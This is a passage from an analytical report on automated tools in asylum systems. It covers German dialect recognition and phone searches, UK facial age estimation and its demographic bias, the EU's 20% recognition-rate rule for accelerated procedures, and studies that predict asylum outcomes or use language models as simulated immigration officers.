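The main source for official recognition rates is the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, another answer to parliament, from November 2023. It puts the rate for Arabic dialects at about 80% in 2017 and 87% in 2023. BAMF (2022) put it at about 85%. Manzotti gives a rate of 75% for the other languages in 2022. BAMF now gives an overall figure of "up to 85%", which is a maximum, not an average.

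At 85% accuracy, DIAS would put 150 of every 1,000 speakers in the wrong group. Nobody knows what share of applicants make false claims about their origin, but the government publishes how often reports fail to support applicants' claims. In 2022, reports failed to support the claim in 22% of 29,632 tests, or about 6,500.

The official figures are compatible with most of DIAS's contradictions being wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants gave a false origin and DIAS contradicted 85 of them. It would also contradict 135 of the 900 honest applicants. The total of 220 matches the official 22%, and 61% of these contradictions would be false positives. This assumes that the test rate holds in practice and that every misrecognised dialect contradicts the applicant's story, neither of which is certain.

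The rate comes from tests of whether the models label recordings correctly, so it excludes mistakes in inferring a country from a dialect. The government gave no breakdown by dialect, so errors could be concentrated among people from border areas or minorities. It is unclear whether a report of 90% is right more often than one of 60%. When members of parliament asked how many results had been wrong, the government replied that there was no "error rate" in that sense, because a report is only an indication of origin.

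An independent evaluation could fill some of these gaps. BAMF had expected evaluation results in 2018, but in July 2022 it said an evaluation was still planned. The technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but nobody had published it by June 2026. The last proper check of the training data was in 2023. Dialects change slowly, so three years may not matter much, but a new check could show whether the recordings include enough people from border areas.

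### Comparison with linguists

Tobias Bocklet, the Nuremberg researcher who advises on the project, said in 2024 that DIAS assigned 86% of dialects correctly, while human experts managed just under 77%. This is a strong argument for the software if the comparison was fair. It may not have been fair if the experts had to pick one of a few labels after hearing two minutes of speech on a telephone, because that is the software's task and not how linguists normally work.

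In a full language analysis, a linguist works with a longer recording and can consider vocabulary, grammar and the person's history. She can explain that someone's vowels come from one town and some of his words from a city where he later worked, or conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide. This takes longer and costs more, and linguists also make mistakes. BAMF orders these analyses only in exceptional cases, when serious doubts remain after the interview, and doesn't count them.

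### How much weight officers give the report

The government says the DIAS report is one indication among many and helps officers ask better questions. The report may also help applicants without papers by reassuring officers who might otherwise doubt them. In the first half of 2023, 81% of reports supported what the applicant had said.

Manzotti objects that the software's report reaches the officer before the applicant has told her story. An officer who has read "Iraqi" may then treat every hesitation about Syrian geography as confirmation that she is Iraqi. BAMF cannot say how much the report influences decisions, and according to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not properly train staff on the tool's limits. Applicants may dispute the result in the interview, but they cannot find out how the software reached it. No court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026.

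The EU's asylum agency wants to build a shared European tool over ten years, backed by a pool of human analysts. Manzotti expects officials to use it during border screening, which they must finish within seven days. An applicant could have her disagreement noted on the form but could not formally challenge the recorded nationality at that stage.

### Reading phones

Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker, had studied in Jordan for years before he applied for asylum in Germany in 2019. He handed over his passport, but a caseworker still connected his phone to a computer for about half an hour. He told Mrkaja that the stated purpose was to check whether he had been in Jordan. German law allowed such phone checks only for people without valid identity documents.

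The software copies what it can from the phone, including text messages and emails but not videos or sound recordings. It then produces a report listing the five countries with which the owner exchanged the most calls and messages, the languages of the texts, the countries of the contacts, browser and location data, and account names. Caseworkers see the report but not the messages themselves.

Phone data can support a true account. If a phone was in Aleppo every night for two years, its owner probably lived there. But people buy phones second-hand, share them and replace them on the journey. A woman from Daraa whose relatives fled to Jordan would mostly call Jordanian numbers. Location data can show where someone has been, including her travel route, but like an accent, it doesn't establish her nationality.

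In the first half of 2023, 73% of the phone analyses gave no usable result, according to Mrkaja. Official figures from 2022 suggest that the analyses refuted the stated identity in only about 3% of cases. The programme had cost €22 million by early 2025. BAMF set no age limit, and in 2022 it read data from 609 phones belonging to minors.

### The 2023 ruling and what changed

Three applicants sued in 2021 with help from the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German legal campaign group. One was an Afghan woman who had no passport but had given BAMF an Afghan identity document and a marriage certificate. A Berlin court ruled in her favour, and in February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court agreed. It held that BAMF had acted unlawfully by reading her phone without first considering less intrusive ways to establish her identity. The court did not need to decide whether the practice also broke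 EU data protection law.

BAMF then required a fully qualified lawyer to approve each demand for a phone's access codes. As before, a lawyer also had to approve any use of the resulting report. An expired passport, an identity card or a driving licence with a photo would normally make the phone search unnecessary. BAMF still read phones before the interview, arguing that waiting could mean a second interview and a longer procedure.

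Parliament later amended the law to separate reading a phone from analysing its data. Sarah Lincoln of the GFF argued that BAMF was using this distinction to get around the ruling by storing the data first and analysing it if other methods failed. Germany's data protection commissioner also considered it unlawful to read phones systematically without checking that this was proportionate.

The practice has since become much less common. BAMF's software produced 9,625 phone reports in the first half of 2023, but in all of 2025 BAMF read only 576 phones and evaluated 324 reports. The German government says officers now decide case by case and that the data remain very important in those cases. It does not say how many of the 324 reports confirmed or refuted anything. The 576 phones equal less than 1% of the number of first-time applicants without papers, so BAMF can evidently handle nearly all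 such cases without this tool.

Courts can limit only the phone searches they know about. In Greece, officials and asylum seekers told Mrkaja's team that police and coastguards routinely take phones for days without explaining what happens to the data.

### Names and forged documents

Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, and clerks have different spelling habits, so one may write "Rashid" and another "Rachid". BAMF's transliteration software gives each Arabic name a single standard spelling, which is useful because inconsistent spellings can make one person look like two.

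The same software also assesses how common the applicant's name is in the country they claim to come from, using about a billion recorded names. This is much weaker evidence. In the first half of 2023, the result supported the applicant's claim in 24% of cases, did not support it in 27% and gave no verifiable indication in 49%. When the name tool gave an answer, it went against the applicant more often than not, while DIAS supported four in five. The two tools test overlapping groups, so many of the name tool's contradictions are probably false alarms. A name may be unusual in an applicant's home country because the family moved there or the parents chose the name of a foreign relative or singer. BAMF does not publish how the prediction works because the developer owns the method.

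Document readers look for more definite signs of tampering. They examine a passport under ultraviolet and infrared light and check the lines of characters at the bottom of the photo page, which include check digits. For the birth date 850312, the machine multiplies the digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results to get 97, and takes the last digit, 7, as the check digit. If a forger changes the year from 85 to 95, the sum becomes 104 and the check digit should be 4.

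A competent forger can calculate a passport's check digits correctly. Chips in newer passports offer better protection, because the issuing state signs their data with a secret digital key and any later change makes the signature invalid. Birth certificates and old identity papers usually have no chip, so examiners or image-recognition software compare the paper, stamps and layout with known genuine examples. This works poorly if the authority has few examples from that district or year. None of these checks can be used on papers that were lost in a flood.

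Even a correct result from a document check can mislead. A corrupt clerk can issue a genuine document with false contents, and BAMF tells its staff to look out for this. Someone in danger from her own government may be unable to ask it for a passport. If she flees on a forged one, she may still be telling the truth about why she left.

### Similar wording in US asylum statements

The United States also uses software to compare asylum applicants' written accounts. The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI uses includes a tool called Asylum Text Analytics, which scans these accounts for common language patterns that may indicate plagiarism and uses graphs to link related cases.

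A simple program of this kind could split each statement into overlapping sequences of five words. If two statements each contain 200 distinct sequences and share 60 of them, they contain 340 distinct sequences in total, an overlap of about 18%. The program could then link all pairs whose overlap is above a chosen threshold and look for clusters. A cluster of 40 statements might lead investigators to one office that sells invented stories.

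In 2012, US prosecutors charged about 30 people in New York, including lawyers and interpreters, over a scheme to invent asylum claims for Chinese applicants. An officer who reads one file at a time could easily miss the pattern, which gives the software a real advantage.

But honest statements can also share wording. An interpreter may translate a common phrase the same way for every client. Legal advisers reuse paragraphs about conditions in a country, and volunteers with little time may start from a template. The most vulnerable applicants depend most on this help because they cannot write English themselves. Family members also often describe the same night, and people detained by the same militia may have suffered the same treatment.

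Matching text in asylum statements is more suspicious in some passages than in others. Forty statements with an identical paragraph about a country's election probably came from one adviser. It is much more suspicious if forty people who claim never to have met all describe the same injury on the same date. A single similarity score would treat the two clusters alike unless the developers had removed background passages first. A client whose adviser added false details without telling her may also be a victim of the fraud and still have a good claim.

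US case law gives asylum applicants some protection when their statements resemble someone else's. *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015) concerned a man whose statement closely resembled his brother's. The Board of Immigration Appeals ruled that judges may count such similarities against an applicant, but must first tell the applicant which passages match, allow a chance to explain them and consider all the circumstances. These steps matter because anyone found to have knowingly filed a frivolous asylum claim can permanently lose access to US immigration benefits. They work best if the applicant learns about the match early enough to find the interpreter or adviser who can explain it.

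## Estimating age from a face

People without papers may also be unable to prove their age. Suppose the farmer whose harvests failed sends his 16-year-old son ahead, and the boy crosses the English Channel alone in a small boat. If immigration officers doubt that he is under 18, they must decide soon after he lands whether to treat him as a child. The Home Office plans to give officers a computer's estimate of a person's age, based on a photograph of their face, starting in 2027.

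### What depends on being under 18

If officers treat the boy as a child, a local authority has to house him, and a responsible adult sits in on his asylum interview. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) adds that caseworkers should give children more benefit of the doubt and consider forms of persecution specific to them, which can include recruitment by an armed group. Many European countries also appoint a guardian for a child who arrives alone.

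If officers mistake a child for an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adults he doesn't know, and the government can detain him and remove him by force. The opposite error can put an adult in a school or care home with children. According to the Home Office's May 2026 guide, *Facial Age Estimation*, some adults say they are children to avoid removal, and some children say they are adults to stay with friends. Other people don't know their age.

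### How officers decide now

When someone who claims to be a child has no valid documents, officers may treat them as an adult only if two officers independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". If officers doubt the claim but the person does not meet that test, they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority. Social workers there often carry out a longer "Merton-compliant" assessment, named after a 2003 court case, which also covers the person's history.

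Officers can make the first decision without a social worker, and it cannot be appealed, so a boy they wrongly treat as an adult must seek judicial review. The UK Supreme Court upheld this policy in 2021, holding that people should challenge individual mistakes rather than the policy as a whole.

### How the software estimates age

The developer trains a neural network on a very large set of photographs of people whose ages are known. The network turns each photograph into numbers and adjusts its weights until it can estimate the age of a new face, much as the visa programs learned from closed files. Unlike facial recognition, it does not identify the person.

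Developers usually report accuracy as mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Suppose the software estimates four 17-year-olds to be 16, 17, 19 and 22. The errors are one, zero, two and five years, so the mean absolute error is two years. The software has placed two of the four children over 18, one of them by four years, even though its average error seems small.

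Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) warn against using this average to judge age checks because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. Their paper is part of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a continuing test programme run by the US standards institute NIST. According to the Home Office guide, even the best systems have an error of around 2.5 years near the boundary between 16 and 18.

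### What a buffer does

In an invented example, there are 1,000 applicants at each of the exact ages 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. The software's estimates for each age follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. About two thirds of the estimates are therefore within three years of the true age, and the mean absolute error is about 2.4 years. The table shows how many people of each age officials would treat as adults if they relied only on the estimate.

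| True age | Cutoff of 18 | Cutoff of 21 | Cutoff of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 252 | 48 | 1 |
| 17 | 369 | 91 | 4 |
| 18 | 500 | 159 | 10 |
| 19 | 631 | 252 | 23 |
| 20 | 748 | 369 | 48 |

With a cutoff of 18, officials would treat 621 of the 2,000 children as adults and 1,121 of the 3,000 adults as children. A higher cutoff, known as a challenge age, adds a buffer. At 21, officials would treat only 139 children as adults, but 2,220 adults as children. At 25, the figures would be 5 and 2,919, so the software would hardly ever identify a 20-year-old as an adult.

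Shops that sell alcohol often use a cutoff of 25, because a 20-year-old who falls below it can show an identity card. An asylum seeker without papers needs a social worker's assessment instead, and until it is finished, an adult takes up a place meant for a child.

A buffer also treats people unequally if the software overestimates the ages of some groups. Suppose it adds two years on average to the ages of people from one region. With a cutoff of 18, it would classify 63% of that region's 17-year-olds as adults, compared with 37% of other 17-year-olds. With a cutoff of 25, those shares would fall to 2.3% and 0.4%. Far fewer children would be misclassified in either group, but those from the first region would be about six times as likely as others to be misclassified, up from 1.7 times.

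### The UK plan

In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced that testing of facial age estimation would begin later that year. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* reports that the government hoped to bring the technology into the asylum system by 2026. In May 2026 the Home Office signed a contract with Cognitec, a facial recognition company in Dresden, and said it would test the technology throughout 2026 and aim to introduce it at the border in 2027.

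Days before the July announcement, the Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, said in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* that he suspected the reason was that "we would have been quite damning about it". The department said it needed "different fields of expertise", according to ChatAI's *Facial Age Estimation AI Faces Scrutiny Ahead of UK Asylum Rollout* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED.

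Opponents have asked the Home Office to stop. Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026) announces an open letter from the organisation and 62 other groups, which object to possible discrimination, inaccuracy, secrecy and loss of privacy. In October, *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), by the legal campaign group Foxglove, accused the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to independently review its test and trial reports.

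### The leaked test

The Home Office already had worrying results when it bought the software. In June 2026 Lighthouse Reports, WIRED and The Independent revealed an internal report from April 2025, which the department had refused to release under freedom of information law, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue.

The Home Office had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, most of them visa and residence permit photographs. The report mainly discusses the best performer, which it does not name, so the results may not be Cognitec's. Lighthouse Reports found that, on average, this algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It was also less accurate for female faces.

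The algorithm was least accurate for people from sub-Saharan Africa. For males, the average error was double that of other groups. For girls under 18, it was 4.6 years, and an overestimate of that size would make a 14-year-old look like an adult. This average doesn't mean that most 14-year-old girls would be judged to be adults, but the algorithm did tend to overestimate children's ages. In 2025, officials questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

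### NIST's figures by sex and region

NIST publishes comparable results for many companies. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds that each of five algorithms estimated to be 25 or older, using good photographs from US immigration offices. The figures come from the August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues' report.

| Developer | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
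|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Idemia | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Innovatrics | 17 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Yoti | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Neurotechnology | 8 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 37 | 6 |

Most of these algorithms overestimated girls' ages more often than boys', and several did worst on East African girls. Neurotechnology's algorithm did worst on East Asian boys, so the pattern depends partly on how a company builds its software. Cognitec's algorithm estimated that 4% of West African 17-year-old boys were 25 or older, but it put no Eastern European boys of the same age in that range.

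Cognitec submitted a newer version in April 2026. Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's data on it and found that it classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good office photographs, and more than two thirds in webcam pictures taken at the border. Across all NIST's photo sets, it classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans. Those figures use a cutoff of 18. With a cutoff of 24, it classified fewer children in both groups as adults, but West Africans were more than ten times as likely as Eastern Europeans to be misclassified. The Home Office has not said which cutoff it will use, if any, so the two-thirds figure does not predict the error rate at Dover.

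Cognitec replied that all the algorithms in NIST's tests are biased, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own software's bias is low compared with that of similarly accurate software. The technology is improving. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from another company, ROC, had a mean absolute error of 2.9 years for West African women and girls and 2.5 for men and boys. These were the lowest errors of any submission. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the gaps between groups are narrowing among the newest algorithms, and that Cognitec's latest version has a smaller error for East African women.

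Better software could therefore remove much of the difference between groups. An error of 2.5 years for everyone would be fairer, but it would still misclassify many people near 18, as in the invented example. NIST's regional results also leave out some relevant countries, including Eritrea, Iran, Iraq and Syria, which are not in any of the six regions listed in NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026).

### Hunger, sun and poor photographs

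The farmer's son may have spent years working outdoors and weeks travelling with too little food. Sun can line the skin and hunger can hollow the cheeks, so a network that has learned to associate these features with older faces may overestimate his age. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a system is used on people or in conditions unlike those it was built or tested on. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of British charities, argues that war, poverty and difficult journeys can make children look older, according to Novara Media's *‘Racist’ AI Age-Detection Puts Migrant Children at Risk, Charity Warns* (2026).

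Nobody has yet measured how large these effects are. Hanaoka and colleagues list sun-damaged skin among the things an algorithm should handle, but do not report its effect separately. The Home Office's leaked report concluded that stress from trauma or travel appeared to affect accuracy, but its authors could not test this systematically. They had pictures of about 500 people taken when officials first met them. These were "routinely worse" than later pictures of the same people, and the authors could not tell whether poor estimates came mainly from the photographs or from the people's health.

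Photo quality has a much clearer effect. In NIST's 2025 results, Cognitec's older algorithm estimated 0.5% of boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older in office photographs, but 5.1% in border photographs. The border photographs were often badly lit or taken from an angle.

Age estimates for the same person can vary even when the pictures are good. NIST ran the algorithms on a 60-second video of a man and found that the estimates jumped between frames even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. It also tested them on nearly 2,000 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. The average error ranged from about 3 years to nearly 11, depending on the algorithm, and most algorithms persistently overestimated his age. Taking several photographs of the farmer's son would smooth out the jumps, but it would not help if the software consistently overestimated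 his age.

### How officers and X-rays compare

Officers also make many mistakes. Between July and December 2025 they assessed 1,885 people as adults, and 17% later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. The true share may be higher, because only somewhat more than half were sent for a full assessment. In an inspectorate sample from 2023–24, which Jha cites, local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. The people who get a second assessment are probably those with the strongest cases, so this sample does not show how often officers are wrong overall.

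The officers' 17% error rate is not directly comparable with the two thirds of 16-year-olds whom Cognitec's software misclassified. The officers' rate is the share of cases where they wrongly judged someone to be an adult, out of all the cases where they judged someone to be an adult. It depends heavily on how many of the people assessed were really adults, whereas the software's figure is the share of children it misclassified. A fair test would have officers and the software assess the same arrival photographs of people whose ages were later established from reliable documents.

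Medical methods can also be wrong. Doctors can X-ray the wrist or wisdom teeth, or scan bones with MRI, and compare their development with reference images from people of known age. But healthy teenagers mature at different speeds, so a fully developed wrist does not prove that someone is 18, and hunger or illness can delay growth. X-rays also expose people to radiation for no medical benefit. The UK has dropped its plans for such tests. The Home Office argued that facial estimates would be much quicker and cost a fraction as much, but its guide gives no error rates for the medical methods, so it does not show that the software is more accurate.

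The Home Office's main reply to its critics is that the software will support officers and "does not replace or overrule human judgement". Officers will not use it if they are already satisfied that someone is a child, and they will treat anyone they remain unsure about as a child until a further assessment. These safeguards are useful, but Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warned Lighthouse Reports that officers would still be prone to automation bias.

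The software's estimate is also less independent of the officers' judgment than it may seem, because it is based on the same faces and officers will use it on people who already look too old to them. If hunger and sun have aged the farmer's son enough to mislead two officers, the software may well overestimate his age too. An estimate of 15 could make the officers reconsider, but an estimate of 22 would add much less evidence than they might suppose.

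## Sorting asylum claims into fast and slow procedures

Once officials have recorded an applicant's identity, age and origin, they have to decide how much time her claim will get. Asylum triage covers three practices. An authority can order the queue, for example by interviewing families with small children first, which changes how long people wait but not how closely officers examine their claims. It can assign applicants to different procedures, so that one gets a few weeks and another half a year. It can also estimate how likely a claim is to succeed before anyone has heard it. These practices often overlap, because an authority that expects to refuse someone has a reason to put them in the quicker procedure.

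The most far-reaching triage rule in European asylum law uses only a nationality and a percentage, so an official with a printed list could apply it without machine learning. Visa models can weigh many more details from an application, but this rule can sort people as firmly as any trained model.

### The EU's 20% rule

Under the Asylum Procedure Regulation, applicants whose nationality has a recognition rate of 20% or lower go into an accelerated procedure. An official explanation on EU Monitor, a site that follows EU lawmaking, presents the threshold as a way to manage applications more efficiently.

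Officers must finish an accelerated examination within three months of the day the applicant lodges the claim. In the regular procedure they have six months, and can take up to six more if the case is complex or too many people apply at once. They cannot extend the three-month limit, even during a surge in applications. The border asylum procedure can last up to 12 weeks, and a return procedure of up to 12 more can follow a refusal, according to a Bundestag paper.

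The choice of procedure also affects what happens after a refusal. If national law allows it, the authority can declare a rejected claim "manifestly unfounded" because the applicant's nationality is below the 20% line. In Germany, the authorities can deport someone refused in the accelerated procedure while their appeal is pending, unless a court grants an urgent request to stop the deportation, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Asylrechtsreform* (2026) explains.

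The regulation still requires an objective, individual examination, and many people from nationalities below the threshold have good claims. In 2025, the recognition rate was 18.4% for Iraqis and 3.1% for Bangladeshis. The efficiency argument for the fast procedure is therefore much stronger for Bangladeshis than for Iraqis, but the rule treats both groups the same way.

The authority can disregard the rate if it finds that the country has changed significantly since the data were published, or that the applicant belongs to a category the rate does not represent. A gay man from Ghana, where the rate is 5.8% and sex between men is a crime, could reasonably argue that he belongs to such a category. An officer can also move a claim to the regular procedure if it raises issues too complex for a quick examination.

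### What the percentage counts

The official list is *Countries of citizenship with an asylum recognition rate for international protection* (2026), published by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat calculated the rates from 2025 decisions in every member state except Denmark. It counted only first-instance decisions, so a refusal later overturned on appeal still counts as a refusal. The authority may consider large differences between first and final decisions only when assessing whether the rate is representative.

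The rates also leave out national humanitarian permits. This helps explain why Venezuela's rate is only 2.2%. Spain decides most Venezuelan claims in the EU, and it has usually given Venezuelans a humanitarian permit instead of refugee status.

Many of the rates are based on few or no decisions. Of the 118 entries on the list, 23 are based on fewer than 30 decisions. Dominica's 17.6% comes from three grants in 17 decisions, and one more grant would have raised it above 20%. Another 18 entries, including Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Marshall Islands, are based on no decisions at all. Eurostat marks their rates as data that "cannot exist" but still lists them among countries at 20% or lower, so Tuvalu's place on the list is no evidence of how strong a Tuvaluan's asylum claim would be.

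Eurostat will publish a new list each year but will not reissue it when member states correct their figures. The European Commission's *Communication on a publication of the specific list of third countries* (2026), a letter to Estonia's ambassador, makes national authorities responsible for checking the live data regularly. If a correction moves a nationality across the threshold for the fast procedure, a country that relies on the published list could put an applicant in that procedure when a country that checks the live data would not.

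### A country that changes after the count

Suppose the farmer's country has had a recognition rate of 8% for years, because most of its applicants came from peaceful cities. In February 2027, after another failed harvest, fighting spreads through his district. He reaches the EU and applies for asylum in September. The latest yearly data cover 2026, before the fighting, so the rule puts him in the fast procedure.

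The next year's figures might not help people from his district much either. Suppose authorities decide 1,000 claims from his country in 2027. Of the 750 applicants who left before the fighting, 8% succeed, which makes 60 grants. Of the 250 who fled it, half succeed, which makes another 125. The overall rate is 18.5%, so the country would stay on the list until the 2028 figures came out in spring 2029, more than two years after the fighting began.

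The exception for changed conditions may not cover him, because the change must have occurred since the *publication* of the data. If Eurostat publishes the 2026 figures in April 2027, a war that began that February would predate publication, even though the figures don't reflect it. An officer could read the provision more generously, treat people from his district as a category the figures don't represent, or decide that his case is too complex for the fast procedure. But the officer would first have to notice the problem, in a procedure meant to take little time. A guidance note from the EU's asylum agency showing that conditions in the country had changed would help, because national authorities must use it as a reference.

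The regulation also accelerates claims from applicants who raise only issues that are irrelevant to international protection, whatever their nationality. An officer could use that ground if the farmer talks only about the rain. If he adds the gunmen later, an officer could find his statements clearly contradictory, which is another ground for acceleration.

Mozambique is a real example of this problem. Two cyclones hit the country in early 2025, and an Islamist insurgency has displaced people in the north since 2017. The recognition rate for Mozambican applicants in 2025 was 1.3%. That figure may fairly describe the applicants as a group, but it gives no way to tell someone from the capital, Maputo, from someone who fled the insurgents.

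An unaccompanied child can also enter the accelerated procedure because their nationality has a low recognition rate. But Germany exempts unaccompanied children from the border procedure unless they pose a security risk. If the farmer's son landed at Frankfurt airport and officials mistook him for an adult, he could lose that exemption and spend weeks in a closed facility.

### The first seven weeks in Germany

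Germany opened 2,093 accelerated procedures and 1,561 regular ones between 12 June 2026, when the rule took effect, and the end of July, according to government figures published in Pforzheimer-Zeitung. Accelerated procedures made up 57% of that total, or 37% if it includes the 2,013 procedures opened solely to determine whether a different EU country was responsible.

These figures cover every reason for acceleration, including the long-standing one that a country is considered safe, so they do not show how many people the 20% rule affected. The number could be large, since Bangladeshis were the EU's biggest group of first-time applicants in June, with 3,495 of 37,075 applications, according to The Brussels Times' *Asylum applications drop 29% in EU as demand shifts across borders* (2026).

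Border procedures are still rare in Germany, which had 282 places for them in September. The EU requires it to provide 374, according to *Abschreckung, Druck und Rechtsverstösse* (2026), a review by the German refugee rights organisation PRO ASYL. When a country's border places run out, officials must give priority to certain groups under the regulation, including people who would be easier to return after a refusal. That is sensible if the aim is removal, but how easily someone can be returned has no bearing on the strength of their claim.

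Clara Bünger, a member of parliament for the Left party, expects the short deadlines to cause more wrong decisions. PRO ASYL says that in airport cases it has followed, officials rushed through complicated accounts of persecution and did not reliably identify people with special needs. Because the organisation supports people who run into trouble, its cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. A better test would compare appeal results for similar applicants just above and just below the 20% line. The early figures also come from a period with relatively few applications. The Brussels Times reported that applications in the EU and its associated neighbours fell to about 332,000 in the first half of 2026, the lowest first-half total since 2021.

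### The UK's questionnaires

The UK has used nationality to speed up approvals. In February 2023 the Home Office began sending questionnaires to about 12,000 people from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen who had applied before 28 June 2022. More than 95% of decided claims from these nationalities had succeeded. After the usual security checks, an officer could grant protection on the written answers alone. Applicants who could not be approved this way would normally get an interview. The Home Office later extended the process to more nationalities.

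Using a group statistic this way is much safer, because a sorting mistake usually only delays the applicant's claim. The main danger to applicants came from the paperwork, which they had to complete in English within 20 working days. The Home Office could treat a claim as withdrawn if the applicant did not reply, so a person who had moved house or could not find a lawyer might lose a claim that would almost certainly have succeeded.

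Withdrawals became a large part of the effort to clear old cases. The Home Office recorded 17,316 withdrawn claims in the year to September 2023, and officials told a parliamentary committee that they did not know where those people were. Of the roughly 112,000 cases it closed in 2023, about 35,000 ended without a decision on the merits. These totals cover all nationalities and include people who left the country or stopped pursuing their claims, so unreturned questionnaires may account for only a small part.

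Over the same period, the share of sampled asylum decisions that met the Home Office's standards in its own checks fell from 72% in 2022–23 to 52% in 2023–24. The immigration inspectorate also criticised managers for prioritising clearing cases over the quality of decisions. That drive also included new staff, targets and shorter interviews, so neither finding isolates the effect of the questionnaires. Granting strong claims on paper could even have improved other decisions by giving officers more time for difficult interviews.

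A favourable list, like an unfavourable one, can go out of date. In the UK, the grant rate for Syrians has since dropped from 98% to 10%, according to EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026). An office still using the 2023 list would select Syrians for quick approval even though it now refuses most of them.

### Predicting who will win

A nationality's past recognition rate is a very simple predictor of asylum outcomes, and researchers have built more elaborate ones. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (2017), Daniel Chen and Jess Eagel used data on 492,903 US asylum hearings held between 1981 and 2013. Their program, which took a vote among many decision trees, classified 82% of cases correctly using only information available before each decision. Recent trends in decisions and the characteristics of judges contributed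 most to the predictions, while information about the case, the court and the news together contributed about a third.

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Matt Dunn, Levent Sagun, Hale Şirin and Daniel Chen predicted the final outcome of asylum cases with 80% accuracy on the day a case opened. They used only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Judges whose decisions were easiest to predict also tended to hold fewer hearings. The researchers thought some of these judges might be making up their minds too early, though a judge who mostly hears simple cases would also need fewer hearings.

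An 80% success rate in predicting asylum decisions is better evidence of a problem in the courts than of a program that can recognise refugees. The forecast can change from refusal to asylum if a clerk moves a woman's file from a strict judge to a lenient one, even though she faces the same danger at home.

A program can also be highly accurate but nearly useless. US immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026, according to TRAC. A program that predicted failure for everyone would have been right about 94.5% of the time and wrong about all 771 people who won. Programs that base their predictions on particular judges' habits also become less useful when those judges leave. In the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, 279 US immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, and only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in 2026 had served before President Trump returned to office.

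No asylum authority is publicly known to use a trained model to predict who will receive protection. Such a model could be more useful to a chief judge or an outside auditor, who could use it to look for decisions that depend too heavily on which judge heard the case and have a person reread those files.

### Language models as simulated officers

Language models can give a verdict on an application without training on past asylum decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as US immigration officers and choose between two invented immigrants in each of 10,000 pairs. The profiles varied in nine ways, including country of origin, education, job plans, language and reason for applying. The researchers could compare the results with those of an earlier experiment that gave people the same task.

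Job plans had the largest effect on the choices of both people and the two models. With GPT-4, having a contract with a US employer rather than plans to look for work raised an applicant's chance of selection by about 97.5 percentage points. Fleeing persecution rather than joining family raised the chance by only 15.6 points, compared with 11.6 among people. GPT-4 also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without permission, while people were 28.7 points less likely to choose such applicants.

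Mao and Zhao see potential for using the models in immigration work because the models' choices closely resembled human ones, though they also found stereotypes about nationality and a preference for privileged groups. The resemblance is not reassuring for asylum, because a job offer has no bearing on whether someone is a refugee, and the Refugee Convention forbids states to punish refugees for entering illegally if they come directly from danger, report promptly and have good cause. When asked to explain its choices, GPT-3.5 treated using an interpreter as a sign of respect for the process, but in an asylum interview the authority normally provides the interpreter.

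The instructions explain some of this. The researchers asked which case was "better for admission", a general immigration question that invites a comparison of economic value. They also allowed only one winner per pair, although in asylum both applicants may qualify, or neither. Current models are far more capable and might apply the refugee definition well if given the law, a full interview record and recent country reports. Testing that would require cases where independent experts agreed on the right answer.

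## AI summaries, policy search and translation in asylum casework

Officers decide asylum claims in the UK, but the Home Office gives them two tools that use a language model to condense the evidence they read first. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions about conditions in an applicant's country. All decision-makers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which is based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

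### How the two tools work

The software produces a summary by giving GPT-4o the transcript and a prompt, a set of written instructions that the Home Office has refused to publish. The model writes new text instead of copying passages. In the pilot version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple.

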